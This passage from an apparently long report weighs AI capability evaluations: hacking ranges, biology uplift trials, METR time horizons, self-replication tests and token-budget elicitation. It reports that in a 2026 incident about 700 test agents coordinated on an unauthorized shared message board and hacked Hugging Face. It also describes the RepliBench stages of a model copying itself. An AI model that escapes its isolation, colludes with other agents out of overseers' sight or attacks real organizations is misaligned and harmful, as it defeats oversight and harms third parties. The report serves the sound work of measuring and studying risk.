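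Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system monitored the network, investigated what the protection detected, or responded to the intrusion. The test therefore can't show whether the models could have stayed hidden, or kept their access once somebody noticed them.

Some of the simplifications weakened the defenses. AISI turned off one set of built-in Windows protections because they worked badly with the software that ran the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Zorz lists both among the limits that AISI acknowledges, along with the narrow goal, which was to gain administrative control rather than to steal data or cause damage.

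The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could have made it easier or harder to attack, because an attacker on a real network would have more to search through but also more ways in. AISI notes that a network running entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, so Zero Energy differs from a typical company's network in more than size.

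The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back, and AISI expects that larger budgets or better scaffolds could improve the results. It therefore describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. That is fair for a network like this one, but AISI didn't test the models against a company with a security team, so the results don't establish a lower bound for that case.

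### Attacks on real software

Zero Energy had no planted route, but AISI still built the network. Irregular's FrontierCyber, released in June 2026, instead uses real products, including phones, routers, databases and browsers. The model gets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where a flaw might be. According to *FrontierCyber*, the system itself confirms success, usually by revealing a hidden flag.

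Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 of these challenges. The model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the companies and projects responsible. Because these flaws were previously unknown, the model couldn't have recalled them from its training data.

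Irregular divides the challenges into four levels of expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Easy challenges than on either. This suggests the levels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for AI models. Irregular has to estimate difficulty before anyone has solved a challenge, so some error is unavoidable, and it checks its estimates against the results afterward.

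Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite. The published percentages imply that this level had fewer than 30 challenges, so the result rules out a high success rate but not occasional success.

GPT-6 Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyScenarioBench, the test of longer attacks. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, and it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. But on Irregular's short tasks, it scored 52% in evasion, which roughly means avoiding defenses, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This qualifies the Zero Energy result, because evasion is one of the skills that an unwatched network tests least.

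Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's finding that the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run, because the two organizations tested different kinds of targets. AISI used a whole network with some protections off and an accidental opening, while many of Irregular's targets were individual products whose makers have spent years strengthening them.

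In one of Irregular's examples, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. With the sandbox on, a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

Irregular's negative finding applies to GPT-6 Astra, not to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It is weak evidence about later models, because the other negative results of 2026 have quickly gone out of date.

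### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows how quickly a cyber test can saturate. Mythos Preview scored 57% in the comparison CAISI published in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to OpenAI figures discussed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

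The gap has at least two possible explanations. The model's training data may have included the older flaws and published accounts of how to exploit them, or the newer flaws may be harder. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but either way, a model's 100% on the original version is weak evidence of how well it would do against current software.

Testers replaced many cyber tests in 2026 for this reason. Besides Irregular, the companies Wiz and Vals AI have been developing new ones, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. The article quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." It also quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.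 Slater sells AI-driven security testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, similarly said AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

Success rates on Zero Energy are already close to saturation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on every attempt, so their results differ only in time and cost.

Using real software postpones saturation but makes comparisons harder. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, and a model could then read about it instead of having to find it. Software makers also fix flaws, which can make a challenge harder or impossible. Irregular therefore compares models only when they attempt the same version of the test at the same time. To draw a trend line, it would have to keep rerunning older models alongside new ones.

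In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that models have become too capable for simpler settings and that tests probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so a model could score lower with one evaluator than with another because it faced a better security team.

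## What do biology scores show about making a weapon?

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but making a biological weapon takes physical work that a person has to do. Most biology evaluations are written tests, so they measure a model's knowledge and the quality of its advice. To find out whether that advice lets people do things they otherwise couldn't, researchers have to run laboratory trials.

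In 2025, a leading model outscored most virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, but models of the same generation didn't significantly help novices complete a set of basic tasks in a laboratory.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organization Epoch AI, explain that the questions are meant to be practically relevant and impossible to answer by searching the internet. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

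Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, under strict scoring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which a test-taker sees four to ten statements and has to pick out every correct one and no others. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only about 24% of the time. A person can therefore know a lot of virology and still score 22%.

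In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their specialties, according to Luca Righetti's 2026 essay for METR. This result shows that o3 was better at choosing the right written advice when an expert had already described the problem, but not that it could run an experiment better than they could.

Ho and Berg still consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other common written tests. In one of those, models have to spot errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

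### AISI's tests of knowledge and advice

Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's private biology questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts, or roughly 23%. By 2025, the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%.

Someone working in a laboratory probably needs advice more than facts. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts', which means it scored about 83% if the comparison is with the biology baseline. AISI also wrote questions that include photographs like those a novice might send when asking for help. Models first beat experts on these in mid-2025.

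AI models grade the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working on how to validate such graders, so the size of the models' lead is less certain than the fact that they lead. Models were also weaker at longer design work. They could find the pieces of a DNA design in online databases but struggled to put them together correctly.

AISI's trial with non-experts also used a written task, and those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. AISI's report doesn't give the success rates needed to convert between the two. But even the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.8 times the odds, is a substantial effect, so models clearly helped people write protocols.

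### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect across a wider range of tasks. They gave novices written and programming problems in biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several frontier models, while others had only the internet. Those with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

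On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. Only ten people took the written tests, so it's unclear how well these figures hold for novices in general.

The best model usually scored higher alone than novices did with models' help, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. On one long virology task, models gave no benefit. Participants with models scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which models are good at. The task also had other problems, including an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out.

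### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these results come from work on paper or on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied novices doing the physical work. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153 participants, who worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

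The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models, but their only laboratory training was in safety. Participants were given goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

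The five tasks together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk stand-ins and kept the tasks separate so that participants never made anything dangerous. They mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
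|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The percentages in the last four rows follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

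The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if models made no difference, four independent tests would have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

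### What the null result rules out

A null result means the data are compatible with no effect, but it doesn't prove there is none. The interval around the estimated effect shows which effect sizes such a trial can exclude.

The trial rules out a large absolute benefit. The share of people who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That upper limit is far below the difference of almost 22 points that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial (18.8% succeeding with the internet and 40.4% with models). Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed experts and superforecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, and most of the forecasters had overestimated the benefit too.

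The trial rules out much less in relative terms. The interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62, so models could have more than doubled a novice's chance of success. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The absolute figure shows that a typical novice with a mid-2025 model could not do this work in eight weeks, since about 95% of them failed. The relative figure matters more if the concern is the few who succeed out of the very large number of people with access to a model. An increase from 6% to 12% would double the number who could do the work, even though most people would still fail.

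Because completion rates were low, the researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks only by coincidence.) The models therefore probably helped somewhat, but this result is less reliable than the main one because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

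People with models also got further before they stopped. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This suggests that some of them might have finished with more time.

### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

One common explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. Ho and Berg single out a physical kind that people learn by doing, such as a feel for handling equipment. Multiple-choice tests can't measure this kind of knowledge, which is also hard to learn from a chatbot.

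The trial gives this explanation some support. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model, possibly because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected novices to find hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

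In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

Better models might not help much with a lack of hands-on skill, but wrong advice also contributed to the novices' failures, so part of the barrier has probably become smaller since the trial. The reanalysis doesn't show how much smaller, because no new group of novices tried the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

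Models can beat virologists on a test and still give novices bad advice because experts wrote the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice may leave out an important detail, and may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models were right only about 45% of the time when they felt 100% confident in an answer. In a laboratory, such misplaced confidence can waste days of work.

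A model can also know a fact but fail to use it at the right moment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria. Results with one-sentence hints indicated that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. The test has just 20 tasks, but it covers a kind of judgment that question sets mostly leave out. Laboratory data are also messier than exam material. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks and noted that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

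### Use, time and materials

The novices in the trial may also have used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

AISI reports the opposite pattern in its internal laboratory studies, where novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern establishes cause and effect, since determined people may both ask more questions and work harder. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but it has published few details of these studies. Without a comparison group's success rate, outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed.

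Limited time probably held the novices back as well. Even with perfect attendance they had only 156 hours, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. Someone trying to make a weapon could spend much longer and practice a failed step until it worked.

In other ways, the trial was much easier than making a weapon would be. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg point out that such laboratories are expensive to set up and hard to acquire secretly. Participants also did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them. Even someone who passed all five tasks wouldn't have shown that they could run a whole project, let alone turn the result into a weapon.

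### Do the scores overstate the danger?

Skeptics argue that written tests measure knowledge, while the main obstacle to making a weapon is physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how models would increase the risk of physical harm, and for realistic tests with clear controls. The trial by Hong and colleagues is such a test, and its main result supports the skeptics. Participants who could use o3, which had beaten 94% of virologists on the VCT, didn't do significantly better than the control group.

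Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion in June 2025, before the trial. They examined the biology tests of eight AI companies and found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to know what those tests measured. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

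Ho and Berg think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Once models started beating experts, companies could no longer point to low scores, which had been their simplest argument that the models were safe, but no one had shown that the models were dangerous. Ho and Berg therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections as a precaution.

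They also reply to the skeptics' two main points. Many people already have access to a laboratory, so equipment isn't an obstacle for everyone. And virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses don't seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles. These replies are reasonable, but they mostly apply to people with some training or connections and do little to show that a complete novice working alone could make a weapon.

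SecureBio, which built the VCT, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that trials with people would be the strongest evidence, but argues that written tests are still useful as weaker evidence. That seems right. A high VCT score is decent evidence that a model can give expert-level advice on a well-described problem, but citing it as evidence that anyone with the model could make a virus is misleading.

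### Do the trials understate it?

The counterargument is that the trial tested the wrong people with old models. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, points out in his essay for METR that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. People may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and others can take months to build useful tools on top of it. A trial that starts soon after a model's release would miss the effects of both.

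Trained people might also benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues note that experts can ask precise questions, spot mistakes and fit good suggestions into work they already understand. A biologist who lacks experience in one area might need only a few correct answers, whereas a novice needs hundreds and the skill to act on them. No published laboratory trials seem to measure how much models help trained biologists. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting them now, though he expects experts to be harder to recruit and success at original research to be harder to define.

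But trained people can already do more without AI, so a model has less to add, and there are far fewer of them than novices. The trial's participants also had it easier than a real attacker would, with free materials, no safety classifiers and no need for secrecy. Righetti himself writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

The trial probably understates what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026, and it probably overstates what an isolated novice without a laboratory could have done in 2025. Neither judgment is based on a direct measurement.

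### Why there is no newer trial yet

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Four frontier models came out while the original was running, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. Companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which leaves too little time for an eight-week trial.

Finding the right staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Much of the team's work wouldn't need repeating, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there.

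Righetti therefore suggests running trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, and using the results to check what the written tests mean. If a trial found a large effect, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards, though it would have accepted some extra risk for a few months. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it after release.

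## What do tests of autonomy add?

Tests of autonomy measure how much of the work a model can do alone, while biology trials measure how much it helps a person who still does the work. Autonomy tests matter most for hacking, which needs no laboratory work.

Skilled hackers are scarce, and a model that works unaided can partly replace them. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest range was $168. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for less than two hours of a specialist's work.

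How many operations one person can run at once depends on how much of the work they still have to do themselves. If the model works at the same speed as the person, someone who does a tenth of the work in each operation can keep ten going, and someone who does a hundredth can keep a hundred going. The last few percentage points of autonomy therefore matter most to an attacker who wants to run many operations at once. After that, the limit is probably money. Some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A well-funded criminal group might pay that, but most lone attackers couldn't.

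### Misuse and loss of control

Autonomy also matters for loss of control, in which a model acts against its own operator. Loss of control requires a model that departs from its instructions, and an attacker would not benefit from such a model.

Evaluators often have the second risk in mind when they test autonomy. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR focused on automated AI research and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. METR gave priority to preventing surprises during development because both threats could arise before a company releases a model, whereas most outsiders can misuse a model only after its release.

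People who cite these scores as evidence about attackers are therefore using a measurement that METR made mainly for another purpose. The scores are reasonable evidence of ability, since a model that can do a long task for itself can also do it for a criminal.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. It refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long a model can keep working. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

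The professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR compares them to freelancers or new hires rather than established staff. This is a fairly good comparison for offense, because an intruder also starts out unfamiliar with the victim's systems.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) rounds this up to a week, but 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.

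A doubling time of 3.6 months is much faster than the long-run trend. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. But METR (2026) had already published a faster estimate in January 2026, when it revised its set of tasks and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or about 2.9 months. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Changing the tasks changed the estimated doubling time by almost a fifth, so the difference between the January and November figures isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

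Success on AISI's hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%, which suggests the same conclusion, though those tasks were well scoped.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR considered its older set of tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, because the best models failed too rarely. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When models complete nearly all the tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modeling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

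Longer tasks solve part of this problem, but someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. Timing a 27-hour task once takes a skilled person most of a working week, and some people will fail the task. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the newest models, a reported horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Some corrections make the models look stronger, since taking failed human attempts into account raised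 horizons by 28 to 47%.

Even when measured perfectly, a doubling of the time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that easier range some time ago, so the finding is a reason to discount some of the earlier growth rather than the recent growth.

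### Clean tasks and real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on messier tasks from the company's own research. According to Udinmwen, the agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff delegated to them. They finished 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of those that required complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

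If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 27-hour horizon implies about 93% success on three-hour tasks, twice what OpenAI's agents achieved. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and staff may use simple scripts for the easiest work or do the hardest themselves. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and about 9 for those at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those longer estimates were extrapolated from a different index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, so the ratios are less reliable than they look. Other evidence points in the same direction, though. Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2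 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The best models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar."

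Hacking is partly like METR's clean tasks and partly like ordinary work at OpenAI. Much of it gives quick, unambiguous feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A model can try something, see the result and adjust, which favors the longer horizons. Other parts give no such feedback, such as deciding which documents are worth stealing or whether a defender's silence means that nobody has noticed the intrusion. A realistic horizon for a whole operation probably lies between the horizons for these two kinds of work, but no published test measures it.

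### How reliable must each step be?

The attack in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. Suppose that a model has the same chance, p, of completing each step, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the operation. Its chance of finishing is p^32. Working backward, the model needs

p = 0.5^(1/32) ≈ 97.9%

to finish half the time, and

p = 0.8^(1/32) ≈ 99.3%

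to finish 80% of the time. To get from 50% to 80% overall, it has to cut its failure rate per step from about 2.1% to 0.7%, or by two-thirds.

A model needs a much lower success rate on each try if it can notice a failure and try the step again. The table shows the rate it would need in that case.

| Chance of finishing all 32 steps | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
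| 50% | 97.9% | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 91.7% | 80.9% |

A model that fails more than a quarter of its attempts can still finish half its operations if it gets two retries. This may be why a modest improvement in noticing and correcting mistakes can look like a sudden jump in ability on long tasks.

The calculation favors the model because it treats every retry as an independent chance of success, which METR's data suggest is only partly true. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only on the tasks with mixed results. On a defended network, each failure could also alert a defender, and a model with the required 85.4% success rate per try would fail its first try on nearly five of the 32 steps.

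How much reliability an attacker needs depends on the aim. A 50% success rate, or a much lower one, is enough for a criminal who will take money from any of a thousand companies, but not for someone with a single chance at a particular target. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Under the same assumption of a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

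### Self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute also tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers. Its RepliBench suite covers four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 of 20 tasks that the institute tracks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

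The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and leave out two of the main difficulties of replication, which are completing several actions in sequence and staying undetected throughout. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all of them only 13% of the time. Uneven chances with the same average would make that figure lower still, and the actual scores were uneven. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

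As of December 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Those results are now more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do, because models can now complete longer tasks.

The tests are also relevant to ordinary crime. Their tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. An attacker whose model could do these tasks would need fewer accomplices, even if the model never copied itself.

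### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody designed the attack as an experiment, but it is evidence about whether agents can break into a real organization, a question that simulations can't settle.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents worked together toward goals that none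 could have achieved alone.

A message board is about the simplest way to coordinate, so the result is more worrying because other groups of agents could easily do the same. METR's tests don't measure this kind of coordination, since they run one agent on one task at a time. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That is a sensible way to define difficulty, but an attacker still benefits from all thousand results. If agents can also divide up work that isn't easily separable, a single agent's time horizon understates what a group can do.

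The incident involved Hugging Face's real systems, which no evaluator had set up for a test, so it isn't open to the common objection that designers make cyber ranges easier than real networks. One success shows that such attacks are possible, at least against one company.

The hack can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has published how many comparable groups of agents had the opportunity and either didn't try or failed, and a failed attempt is less likely to attract an investigation. Unlike these agents, an ordinary criminal would have to pay for hundreds of agents and either get around a developer's safeguards or settle for a weaker open-weight model. The hack is strong evidence of what frontier agents can do outside a simulation, but much weaker evidence of what most attackers could get them to do.

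## How much more could a determined attacker get out of a model?

An attacker who wants more from a model than its testers got can let it work for longer, give it better tools, rerun it after a failure or train it further. They can also wait for better versions and tools. Researchers have measured most of these sources of the elicitation gap, but usually one at a time and on different tests, so nobody can simply add the figures. The gap seems to be largest in hacking, and an attacker can close parts of it with few resources.

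### Token budgets

AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the estimated 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models that attempted the hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a cyber range where AISI allows 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving at the limit. No model has finished that range with a budget below 30 million, so every model would have failed to finish it under the 2.5 million limit.

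A tight limit hurts most on long tasks. AISI finds that a task a person could do in a minute costs a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week of work costs billions. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed = c × t^b

where t is the time a skilled person takes, c is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1. If tokens were the only thing holding models back, a budget 20 times as large would let them do tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so models must also fail long tasks for other reasons.

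The token limit also makes the trend look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months under the lower limit, it would double about every 2.9 months under the higher one.

An attacker can afford these budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study by AISI and Irregular, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Returns diminish, because each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million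 tokens, or $130 an attempt at the same price per token.

At $130 an attempt, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost an evaluator $130,000 for a single model. An attacker with one target pays for only a handful of attempts, so evaluators have a financial reason to stop testing at a point where many attackers would keep trying.

Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that already allows large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Laboratory work gives feedback much more slowly, so a larger token budget probably raises biological risk less than cyber risk, although none of these benchmarks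 tests that directly.

### Scaffolds and later tools

The UK AI Security Institute used SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, to compare simple scaffolds with the best ones from outside developers. The advantage of the best scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and had shrunk by late 2025. Models may need less help than they used to, or they may have been running out of unsolved problems on that test.

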